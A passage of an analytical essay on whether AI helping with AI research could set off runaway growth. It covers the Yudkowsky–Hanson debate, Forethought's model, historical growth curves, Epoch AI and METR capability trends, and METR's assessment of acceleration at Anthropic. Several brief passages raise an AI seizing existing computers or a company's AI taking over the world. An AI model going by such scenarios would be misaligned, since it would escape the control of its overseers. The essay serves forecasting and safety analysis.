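An error that is small at the historical scale can become large in the self-improvement loop. If λ is between 0.4 and 0.8, tripling a team makes discovery 1.6 to 2.4 times as fast, a range that noisy data can easily hide. A 900-fold increase in labour, the starting point of Forethought's August 2025 model, would make it 15 to 230 times as fast.

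### Brains of constant speed

Yudkowsky thought that the human record understates what a closed loop could do. His simplest example is Moore's law. He asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil why a chart of computing power continued the same trend past the point where computers would be a billion times as powerful as a brain. Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines would supply the inventions to keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought this reversed cause and effect. Chips improve every 18 months because of the work engineers do in those months, so faster engineers should need less time. He calculated that physics allows thought at least a million times faster than a brain's, and at a million times the speed a year of thought would take 31 seconds.

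If the engineers run on the chips they design, the first doubling of speed takes 18 months, the second nine, and the third four and a half. If the halving continues, infinitely many doublings fit into 36 months. Yudkowsky did not believe this figure, but he thought progress would be much faster than the old trend.

The calculation leaves out the growing number of people that Moore's law has required. If they are included, using the values for chips given earlier (λ = 1, β = 0.2), each doubling takes 57 per cent as long as the one before, instead of half, and the series ends after 42 months. The need for more people makes little difference here, but manufacturing time could matter a lot. If each new generation of chips took at least six months and doubled the speed once, the first doubling would take 18 months, the second 9, and every later one 6, so growth would become exponential.

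Yudkowsky also notes that in 2004 processors largely stopped getting faster at carrying out successive steps. Later chips would have let more AI engineers run without making each one much faster. By 2013 he no longer expected Moore's law to matter much, because an AI could improve its algorithms or take over existing computers without waiting for a factory.

He also argued that any regular curve of rising difficulty that prevents an explosion would wrongly imply that human engineers make slower-than-exponential progress. The argument holds only if the number of engineers is constant, because if it grows steadily, exponential progress is compatible with any r. His conclusion is safer for chips than for fields where effort grew faster than output.

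### What hominid brains can show

Yudkowsky's other argument is about the returns to better minds. Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, by keeping random changes that helped. If each improvement had been much harder to find than the last, the later stages should have taken much longer. But he puts the interval from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* at 3.2 million years and the interval from *Homo erectus* to modern humans at 1.8 million.

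Yudkowsky also argues from brain size. A human brain is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's and uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If a mutation let a brain do the same work with 5 per cent less energy, and further thinking had little value, natural selection would have favoured a smaller brain that used less energy. Hominid brains grew instead, so Yudkowsky infers that better neural design increased the benefit of a larger brain.

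However, intervals between fossils measure only time, and selection for intelligence may have become much stronger in each generation once hominids competed mainly by thinking. Yudkowsky replies with a result from population genetics. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a probability of about 2s of spreading through the whole population, and this takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations, where N is the population size. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage has a 6 per cent chance of spreading and needs 875 generations. With a 0.3 per cent advantage, it would have a 0.6 per cent chance and need 8,750 generations. The evolution of intelligence would therefore have nearly stopped if the benefits of each mutation had collapsed.

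This reply concerns fitness, which differs from intelligence. Yudkowsky concedes that if hominids competed for the cleverest mates, a tiny mental advantage could have brought a large reproductive advantage. Much of the human lead over chimpanzees may also come from language, which let knowledge accumulate across generations and can be invented only once by a species. He doubts that all such thresholds have already been crossed.

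Even on Yudkowsky's reading, the evidence does not clearly imply hyperbolic growth. He describes the record as linear or somewhat steeper. If it is linear, a constant pressure added a constant amount of intelligence per million years. If the mind then replaces natural selection, and the speed of improvement is proportional to its intelligence, growth is exponential, as in the case r = 1. That growth might still be extremely fast, since an engineer can do in a day what takes evolution thousands of generations, and much of Yudkowsky's case rests on that difference in speed. But whether the record is linear depends on how one measures intelligence, and he admits that one can learn very little quantitatively from brain size. The evidence does count against the view that every modest gain in intelligence requires a huge increase in hardware.

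### Hanson's case for shared progress

The economist Robin Hanson argued with Yudkowsky about these questions in blog posts in 2008, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that uses its tools to improve its tools, and keeps the results to itself until it can take over the world. He thought the closest real case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could become a set of rapidly improving tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But these inventions did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving its own tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed.

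Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate among a large community of builders and users. He added that the transitions to farming and industry had produced far less lopsided winners than some earlier ones, such as the origin of life, where one form seems to have eliminated every rival. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily between competitors.

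Yudkowsky agreed that it matters how easily innovations leak to competitors. Hominids pulled ahead of chimpanzees, he wrote, because their genetic improvements could not spread to other species, whereas China can grow quickly by importing knowledge from richer countries. He expected AI projects to resemble the hominids, because their designs would be incompatible and they would keep many secrets. But he granted that open-source chess programs had improved faster by sharing code, and this moved him some way towards Hanson's view.

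Neither Hanson's nor Yudkowsky's evidence distinguishes well between the two models. Hanson thinks Engelbart failed because no small team can supply all the necessary insights. Yudkowsky thinks the feedback loop was too weak, because better software didn't change the team's brains. Both models are also consistent with the rise of humans over chimpanzees, and neither man cites a case of a mind that redesigned itself.

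Their dispute was also mainly about who would benefit from acceleration. Hanson himself expected growth to accelerate. He extrapolated from four earlier transitions (animal brains, humans, farming and industry) to a new era in which the economy would double in somewhere between a week and a month. His evidence is still relevant to whose research effort to count, because a company that relies on the whole industry's insights could achieve less alone than its own record suggests.

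### More copies, faster thinking or better judgement

Hanson's forecasts relied largely on copying human-level minds. Yudkowsky expected adding more minds to help less than making them larger or faster, and improving their design to help most. A fast researcher can replace several slow ones by doing their tasks in turn, but the reverse is not always possible because some steps depend on the results of earlier ones.

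One of Yudkowsky's examples is a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov and a team of more than 50,000 people, about 5,000 of whom voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its strongest members could have alone, but Kasparov still won. Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov had apparently been reading the team's online discussions, which substantially weakens the example.

Forethought puts numbers on the difference between copies and speed, using the 30 AI systems, each 30 times as fast, that replace every human researcher in its model. It gives labour half the weight in research and applies the penalty for duplicated work, λ = 0.6, only to the extra copies:

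speed-up from 30 times as many researchers = 30^(0.5 × 0.6) = 2.8

speed-up from thinking 30 times as fast = 30^0.5 = 5.5

Having more researchers who also think faster speeds up progress about 15 times. Speed matters twice as much as the number of researchers here, but only where thinking time limits progress. Yudkowsky notes that physicists waiting for a particle accelerator would gain little from thinking faster, and AI researchers may similarly have to wait for chips.

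Better judgement is harder to include. A commenter on Forethought's model objected that, within months, the best AI researchers might do work that no number of ordinary people could match. A researcher who had understood the entire internet would approach problems from a new direction and might easily come up with many ideas that everyone else had found nearly impossible. The rate at which people ran out of easy ideas would then be a poor guide to what that researcher could find.

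Davidson agreed that most of the progress would probably come from better researchers and that literal copies could not replace a genius. The model instead converts a small gain in ability into an equivalent number of average researchers, and then repeats that step. In Davidson's illustration, one step up in ability is worth three times as many researchers and makes progress 1.5 times faster. Between five and six such steps make progress ten times faster, which in the model is equivalent to having about 500 times as many researchers. Davidson called this unrealistic for real copies, because adding more would eventually stop helping, but reasonable if each further step in ability keeps bringing the same gain.

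That condition is the weak point, and even the size of the first steps is uncertain. The model's central values imply that ten times as much effective compute makes research four times faster. Davidson's recalculation from a survey of AI researchers and an estimate by Greenblatt gave only 2.2 times. With the other central values unchanged, that would lower r from 1.2 to about 0.7, although the lower figure leaves out the extra copies and speed that the same compute would provide. The survey may also understate the gains, because it compared median researchers with top ones, and Davidson suspects that gains are larger at the very top, where nobody else has already taken the easy ideas.

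Historical records of staff and progress cannot show how many ordinary researchers it would take to match one far more capable than any human. The same records are consistent with ten being enough and with no number being enough, because nobody has yet built such a researcher. Comparisons between more and less able people give some evidence about small increases in ability, but none about increases beyond the human range.

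### Duplicated work and missing skills

AI researchers might also contribute less than data on human researchers suggest. The penalty for duplicated work determines how much a very large workforce can add, but Forethought knows of no good evidence for setting it at 0.6. Copies of one model may duplicate each other's work more than people do, because they start with the same knowledge and may have the same ideas.

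Yudkowsky had the impression that the world changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, despite a vast increase in the number of scientists. One possible explanation is that discoveries have to build on one another in sequence, which would also limit a large AI workforce. He favored a different explanation, that human institutions and the need to train every scientist separately slowed progress. AI systems could avoid separate training by copying skills directly. The two explanations imply very different values of λ for AI, and the growth in the number of scientists fits both.

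AI researchers may also lack some of the skills that human researchers have. Forethought's model begins only when AI can replace every human researcher, and it assumes that nobody pauses the work to understand the results or check their safety. Real systems may program very well but still choose poor experiments, which would leave people as a bottleneck. In the discussion of the model, Davidson also named its treatment of training data as one of its biggest weaknesses, because AI researchers would have to create much of that data themselves.

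### How far away are the limits?

In their analysis for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden estimated the distance to the efficiency ceiling by using human learning as a halfway mark. A brain performs the equivalent of perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 30 years of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations. They assumed that training the first AI able to take over research would take about 10²⁸, or 10,000 times as many. Allowing for uncertainty, they put this gap at a factor of 100 to 1 million.

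They then listed ways in which software could learn more efficiently than a brain:

| Possible improvement | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Much more data for a network of the same size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Only material relevant to the job | 3 to 10 times |
| Better-quality material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the traits that make some people cleverer | 3 to 10 times |
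| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| Direct communication between copies | 3 to 10 times |

The largest figure comes from the Chinchilla rule, under which a model should be trained on about 20 pieces of data per parameter. A brain has about 10¹⁴ connections but takes in only about 10⁹ pieces of data in 30 years, if it processes one each second. By that rule the brain is severely undertrained, though the rule may not apply to brains.

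The gains multiply to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden cut the upper figure to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high and some gains might overlap. They then added the gap between AI and human learning, which gives the total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude used in the model.

Another commenter on Forethought's model asked why a better learning algorithm should bring at most a 30-fold gain and not a 3-million-fold one. Davidson agreed that this figure was especially ungrounded. Many of the estimates came from asking people with relevant expertise to guess. The limit for hardware is firmer because it rests on physics. Davidson calculated that computers could perform about six orders of magnitude more operations per joule than a brain before reaching a basic thermodynamic limit, or more with reversible computing. No comparable calculation exists for software. Past efficiency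 gains help little, because they mostly show how much less compute is needed for the same ability, whereas the software limit concerns how much ability a fixed amount of compute can produce.

Davidson reran the model with the upper limit set 16 orders of magnitude above human learning instead of 10. The probability of at least three years of AI progress in one year, originally 57 per cent, hardly changed. The probability of more than ten years of progress in one year rose by about 10 percentage points, from a little under 20 per cent. The probability of more than 15 years of progress within four months rose from almost zero to about 10 per cent.

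The three-year result is insensitive to r because it depends mainly on the initial jump when AI takes over. The model's median jump makes software progress eight times faster, and software accounts for half of recent AI progress, so a year at that pace would bring four years of progress even with no further acceleration. Ten years of progress requires efficiency to rise by ten orders of magnitude. The original model draws its limit on efficiency gains uniformly from 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, so this outcome is impossible in about 40 per cent of simulations, whatever the value of r.

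## Can the shape of a growth curve reveal a feedback loop?

Every estimate of r needs a record of research effort, and that record is poor for AI. A second kind of test needs only a series of outputs. If progress speeds up further progress, the growth rate should rise with the level already reached. Researchers can therefore fit an exponential, a hyperbola and other curves to the series and see which best predicts later points. The longest series tested this way cover most of human history.

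### Population and output since prehistory

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to 2,000 years of world population estimates. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. They chose the exact day as a joke, but the curve matched past estimates well enough to need an explanation.

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) describes a feedback loop between population and technology. An invention costs the same to develop however many people use it, and more people means more inventors, so technology should improve faster when population is larger. For most of history, better technology fed more people instead of making each person richer. Together these assumptions imply that the growth rate of population is proportional to its size.

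Kremer tested whether larger populations grow faster, using estimates from one million BC to 1990. Annual growth was about 0.52 percentage points higher for each additional billion people, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through zero. At that slope, a population of 3.02 billion in 1960 would have become infinite after 1/(0.0052 × 3.02), or about 63 years, in 2023.

Kremer also ran a test that used no ancient population counts. When the last ice age ended, rising seas cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have had more advanced technology when contact resumed around 1500. The regions' technology levels did follow the exact order of their land areas. This is better evidence for a causal loop than any fitted curve, although it rests on only four regions.

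Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, instead modelled world output as a few periods of steady growth, each replacing the last. His May 2000 revision uses 54 estimates going back two million years. In his preferred fit, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. This model's average error was 1.7 per cent, against 10 per cent for the best hyperbola, which went to infinity in 2004. But the model has eight adjustable constants, while a hyperbola has two or three, and Hanson compared them on the same data he had used to fit them.

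If the next growth mode speeds growth up as much as earlier ones did, output would double every one to two weeks. Fitting a plain sum of four exponentials to the same data gives doubling times from about 18 days to four years. Hanson (2000), a later revision, suggests a doubling time of days.

The hyperbola returned in Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, written for the funder Open Philanthropy. The technical paper behind it, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), uses this equation for world output, Y:

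growth rate of Y = s · Y^B + δ + random shocks

The constants are s and δ, and δ covers influences such as depreciation. B is the strength of the feedback. Growth is exponential if B is zero and hyperbolic if it is above zero. Roodman treats history as one of many possible random paths, so an epidemic in one century can delay everything that follows. Using data from 10,000 BC onward, he estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Ignoring δ, each doubling of world output therefore raises the growth rate by 46 per cent.

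| Study | Series | Curve | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues, 1960 | Population, 2,000 years | Hyperbola | Infinity in 2026 |
| Kremer, 1993 | Population since 1,000,000 BC | Growth rate proportional to population | Infinity in about 2023, if fertility had not fallen |
| Hanson, May 2000 | Output since 2,000,000 BC | Three exponential modes | A faster mode within a century |
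| Roodman, 2020 | Output since 10,000 BC | Hyperbola with random shocks | Infinity in 2047 (median) |

In Roodman's model, the chance that output never explodes is about one in 10⁶⁹. That figure assumes the equation holds forever, which Roodman doesn't believe, since infinite output is physically impossible. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries make it look.

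### What happened after 1960

Population growth peaked at about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and had fallen to 1 per cent by 2020. Kremer's line predicts 2.8 per cent even for the smaller population of 1990. Growth slowed because people had fewer children as they grew richer. The world average fell from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. Extra output therefore no longer led to as many extra inventors, which weakened the feedback loop. Kremer's fuller model allows for this change, but data from before 1900 could not have shown when it would happen.

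World output kept growing because incomes rose, but it did not keep accelerating. US income per head has grown by about 1.7 per cent a year since 1820, and for several decades world growth has been slower and steadier than Roodman's equation predicts. Hanson's preferred curve has also overpredicted growth so far. It showed the economy approaching a doubling time of 6.3 years, but the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years.

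Roodman thinks the steady growth is harder to explain than the acceleration. If an economy reinvests its output in every input, including people and technology, it tends either to take off or to collapse. The condition for take-off is again that r + α exceeds 1, but α now covers all the ordinary inputs, not just capital. In Roodman's illustration α is 0.9, so any r above 0.1 is enough. He reworks the figures from Bloom and colleagues and gets an r of about 0.25 for the US economy. That would be enough if output were reinvested in every input, but at present money buys machines and not more people. Roodman names AI as the most plausible cause of a new acceleration.

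### A smooth curve or a few jumps?

If growth has followed a single hyperbola, that implies a feedback loop has run throughout history. If growth jumped once or twice, for separate reasons, there may be no such loop to project. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, found almost no evidence favouring the hyperbola over a single transition around the Industrial Revolution. The early figures are mostly guesses. As far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in an older book.

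An error in one population estimate is enough to erase the early acceleration. Kremer's table has 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500, so growth averaged 0.037 per cent a year before AD 1 and 0.061 per cent afterwards. If the true figure for AD 1 was 255 million, one and a half times Kremer's estimate, the rates become 0.042 and 0.034 per cent, which means growth slowed after AD 1.

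Kremer argued that random errors work against his result, because an undercount at one date makes a small population appear to grow quickly afterwards. He was right about random errors, but his argument does not apply to figures that a historian filled in with some pattern of growth in mind.

A commenter on Garfinkel's essay accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are close to useless, but argued that discarding them removes evidence against the hyperbola as well as for it. The commenter added that in the better data from 1500 onwards, growth rose fairly continuously, which a few separate exponentials fit badly. They also need more adjustable constants, which should count against them.

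The commenter is right that the modern data show a long acceleration rather than a sudden step. But a single drawn-out transition would produce much the same pattern, and only data from before 1500 could show whether growth was already accelerating.

### Epoch AI's contest between eight curves

AI has a much shorter record, but a far better measured one. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves on four measures of ability:

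- The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), extended back to March 2022.
- METR's time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI completes half the time. Epoch AI used its logarithm, so steady doubling gives a straight line.
- An index built from several mathematics benchmarks.
- An index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which a model gets five attempts to submit working machine-learning code and has no outside tools.

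From slowest to fastest growth, the candidates were:

| Curve | What happens to the pace of progress |
|---|---|
| Straight line | It stays constant |
| Reasoning split | Reasoning models and other models each have their own constant pace |
| Line with a possible bend | It changes at most once, at a date the data choose |
| Line with a logarithmic term | It rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | It rises by the same amount each year |
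| Power law | It rises as a power of elapsed time |
| Exponential | It rises by a growing amount each year |
| Hyperbola | It becomes infinite at a finite date |

Reasoning models, which appeared in 2024, work through a problem at length before answering. Splitting them from other models gives them a separate line, which can start higher and rise more steeply.

Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted data they had not been fitted to. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024 and measured the curve's errors in predicting later results. It then added one observation at a time, refitting the curves and measuring their errors again, until it reached the end of the series. Before comparing the curves, it chose errors over the following six months as the main score. The broad conclusions were the same across four ways of preparing the data, which included using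 only record-setting models and using only the main numbered releases of three companies.

The reasoning split performed best on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump, followed by a trend two to three times as steep as before. On WeirdML, a single straight line performed best. That may be because companies have not trained their models for such restricted conditions, but the series also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a bend would be hard to detect.

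The single straight line did clearly worse than the split line on the first three measures, but several other accelerating curves came close to the split line on each. Epoch AI repeatedly dropped an observation, or a tenth of the days, and counted a model as close if it did better than the best one in at least 5 per cent of these trials. The study therefore shows that progress sped up on these measures, but not whether it sped up once or is still speeding up.

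Those possibilities have opposite implications for a feedback loop. Two straight lines describe a new method that raised the pace and then left it constant, while the curves at the bottom of the table describe a pace that keeps rising. The split has an unfair advantage, because Epoch AI knew in 2026 where to divide the models and a forecaster at the start of 2024 did not. But the split also has a known cause. Within a few months, companies greatly increased their use of reinforcement learning and let models use more computation on each answer. People chose to expand both inputs, and progress that speeds up for that reason is not self-sustaining.

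### Has the doubling time kept shrinking?

A few more months of data can distinguish between curves that earlier data could not tell apart. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that the trend might have sped up recently. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. METR revised its tasks in January 2026. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, the doubling time on the new set was about four months for models from 2024 and 2025, and about three months for those from 2025 alone.

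By then doubling times seemed to be shrinking steadily, as hyperbolic growth requires. The next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

This fits an exponential that became steeper once, around 2024, much better than a curve that keeps steepening. Greenblatt's two figures imply that the doubling time was shrinking by roughly 60 days a year. Had that continued, the doubling time would have fallen to about five weeks by November 2026 and would reach zero in 2027. Even the average doubling time over the two years to November 2026 would have been about 2.7 months. A hyperbola that steepens more slowly and diverges later could still pass through all the points.

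The same update shows little sign, by November, of the early slowdown that the forum post had predicted. According to the post, doubling times would return to seven months in 2026 or 2027, because reinforcement learning would by then use so much of the available computing power that companies could no longer expand it quickly.

### Why a distant divergence is hard to see

Suppose that an ability doubles every six months at first. Under exponential growth it goes on doing so. Under hyperbolic growth the doubling time falls steadily to zero, either ten years or three years from now. The number of doublings so far would be:

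| Years elapsed | Exponential | Hyperbola, infinite after 10 years | Hyperbola, infinite after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 6.6 |
| 2.9 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 20.4 |

A researcher who doesn't know the starting pace in advance has an even harder task than the table suggests. Over the first two years of the ten-year hyperbola, an exponential drawn through the first and last points stays within 9 per cent of it, while METR (2026) puts the usual error in a time horizon at about a factor of two in each direction. A hyperbola becomes easy to recognise only after a good part of the time to divergence has passed, and by then a warning would be much less useful.

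Measurement errors have grown as models have become too capable for the tests. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, a gap equal to more than a year of progress at the current pace. Lee adds that some of the apparent acceleration may be a statistical artifact.

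One reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four curves to the results for individual tasks, including a straight line, a quadratic and a curve that levels off. All four matched the past equally well. The straight line gave a 95 per cent interval of June 2031 to October 2033 for when AI would manage tasks that take a person 125 years, and the quadratic gave July 2028 to March 2032.

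Errors affect trends less than single values, since a mistake that doubles every model's horizon leaves the doubling time unchanged. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for failed human attempts and for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. Individual horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by at most 10 per cent. An error that grows with task length, however, would change the doubling time. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, their times would understate how long those tasks take an ordinary expert. The recent horizons would then be too short, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

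### Straight on one scale, curved on another

Better data would not remove a deeper problem, which is that most measures of AI ability have no natural unit. Suppose that one new model comes out each year, and that three indices rate them:

| Year | Index A | Index B | Index C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| 3 | 30 | 20 | 16 |
| 4 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| 5 | 50 | 60 | 23 |

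Index A rises in a straight line. Index B is 600/(60 − A), a hyperbola that reaches infinity in year 6, when A, still rising steadily, reaches 60. Index C is ten times the base-2 logarithm of A/10, and it flattens out. All three rank the models identically and contain the same information, so we can't say whether progress is accelerating without some outside reason to prefer one of them.

Time horizons are better than a pure index in this respect, because hours of human work have a meaning outside the test. But equal multiples of time need not be equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming they are. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes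 to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, so its successors had to pass through this easy range, and some of their rapid gain in minutes may have required little gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they question how much gain in ability a given multiple represents.

An AI that could complete half of the tasks at every length would have an infinite time horizon without being infinitely capable. Hyperbolic growth in time horizons could therefore mean only that AI was approaching that success rate at every length. Time horizons also depend on the kind of work. METR found them to be 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight than for software tasks.

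A growth curve can test for a feedback loop only if its vertical axis measures how much research the AI can do, because that is what feeds back into the pace of progress. If an index rises in a straight line and every ten points represent a doubling of research capacity, that capacity is growing exponentially. If the first ten points represent a doubling and the next ten a quadrupling, it is growing faster than exponentially, even though the line is still straight.

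Some tests now resemble research more closely. In the November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI cautions that its three accelerating measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so they could rise faster even if poor judgement still held research back.

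OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's agents complete its own research tasks. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. How these gains compare depends on the scale, since they are nearly equal in percentage points, but the first is a doubling and the second almost a tripling.

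Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses company data of this kind to argue that the length of real tasks AI can handle is growing far more slowly than benchmark horizons. This is a serious objection to measuring research capacity with benchmark curves, but a few months of data cannot establish the shape of the slower curve either. Even if a bend were confirmed, to find its cause researchers would still have to look inside the companies, as METR did in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and separate the help AI gives from the effects of more people and more chips.

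## Has progress sped up since AI began to help with AI research?

Help from AI could cause a one-time doubling in the pace of AI research at any value of r. In a self-sustaining loop, the pace would keep rising even if the number of staff and chips stayed fixed.

Suppose a company's capability index rose by 8 points a year before AI began to help with its research. If AI help doubles that rate once, the index rises by 16 points in the first year and every year after. In a feedback loop, it might rise by 16 points in the first year, 20 in the second and 27 in the third, with no extra people or chips. The first year's data can't distinguish between the two cases.

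No AI company has held its inputs fixed, so nobody has observed the second pattern. Researchers can still check whether discovery has sped up since AI began to help and estimate how much extra research each improvement in AI brings.

### Public records of discovery

METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) examines public records of discoveries for changes in slope. It highlights January 2026 as when the effects of AI might become visible. AI agents gathered and analysed the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

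Seven of the records concern optimisation:

| Series | What it tracks | Recent history |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | Chess strength on fixed hardware | About 675 Elo points gained since 2013, at around 50 a year |
| Gurobi | Speed of a commercial solver for mixed integer programs | Gains of 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% in the releases of 2022 to 2025 |
| MIPLIB | Best known solutions to a public library of such programs | Largest waves of improvement in late 2019 and early 2020 |
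| Matrix multiplication | Proved upper limit on how fast the number of steps grows with matrix size | Exponent fell by 0.43 from 1969 to 1990, but by only 0.0024 in six steps after 2010 |
| CIFAR-10 | Time to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on one chip | An AI system cut the 2.59-second record by about 23% |
| nanoGPT | Time to train a small language model to a fixed loss | Regular progress since September 2025, with five contributions credited to AI |
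| Hutter Prize | Compression of a gigabyte of Wikipedia text | No new record since October 2023 |

METR found no clear acceleration in any of the series. These data can only show whether AI help speeds up improvements to algorithms, which is one link in the self-improvement loop, because a better chess engine or compression program does no research itself. Several of the series are too sparse or end too early to show even that. The last Gurobi release in the data came out in 2025, before the suspected change, and the compression contest can go years without a new record.

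Stockfish is a better test. A third party plays each development version 20,000 times against a fixed opponent, so a doubling of the pace would soon be visible. But a language model is credited in only one change to the program, a July 2026 patch that makes it 0.6 per cent faster. That speedup is worth less than one Elo point by the conversion rule given earlier. The steady pace may therefore mean that few people have used AI on Stockfish, and it is weak evidence of what AI could do there.

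People have tried harder with nanoGPT, where the five contributions credited to AI make up a fairly small share of the total progress. Progress did speed up after a slow period from January to August 2025, and METR can't rule out that some contributors used AI without mentioning it.

Reports of software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that attackers could exploit, look completely different. The table extends each 2026 count to a full year at the same pace:

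| Software | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026 | Full-year pace compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL, a data-transfer tool | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times |

For cURL and OpenSSL, most of the additional reports name an AI system or a company that specialises in AI security. Only 11 per cent of the Firefox reports and 1.3 per cent of the Microsoft ones do. The counts also exaggerate the change that matters to users, because reports of serious flaws have generally increased less than reports of minor ones. According to the security company VulnCheck, the number of flaws that attackers were known to exploit rose by 10 per cent from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while reports of all flaws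 rose by 45 per cent.

In August, mathematics was somewhere in between. Monthly submissions of new combinatorics papers had roughly doubled since January, from 377 to 743. But METR called the evidence from long-standing lists of open problems weak, because AI had helped solve only three of the problems on them.

METR offers several possible reasons for the contrast. People may have spent far more on running AI to look for vulnerabilities. Anthropic alone pledged up to $100 million in free use of its models for this purpose. AI may also be better suited to some problems than others, and discoveries may be harder to track in some fields. Companies may also keep their discoveries secret, which seems especially likely for improvements to AI itself.

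The improvements companies have disclosed are modest. METR cites Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that made one component of the Gemini model 23 per cent faster and so cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 had helped make text generation over 15 per cent more efficient. If efficiency triples every year, a 1 per cent gain is about three days' progress and a 15 per cent gain about six weeks'. Only someone with access to the companies' data can tell whether they have many more such gains that they haven't disclosed.

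### Inside one company

METR obtained such access for its assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and staff numbers, records of what the company spent on running AI agents, and internal estimates of algorithmic efficiency. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mainly for data analysis.

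The main measure of progress was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI), which had risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had therefore made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old pace.

This result depends on the choice of data and method:

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
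|---|---|
| Main estimate, including unreleased models | 1.9 |
| Earlier estimate, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Range over alternative methods | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may also overstate the improvement in other work.

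METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. But if compute kept contributing at its old rate, software progress must have sped up by more than total progress did. For example, suppose compute used to supply half of each year's gain and still adds the same amount. If the total yearly gain is now 1.9 times as large, software's part has grown from 0.5 to 1.4 times the old total, a 2.8-fold increase.

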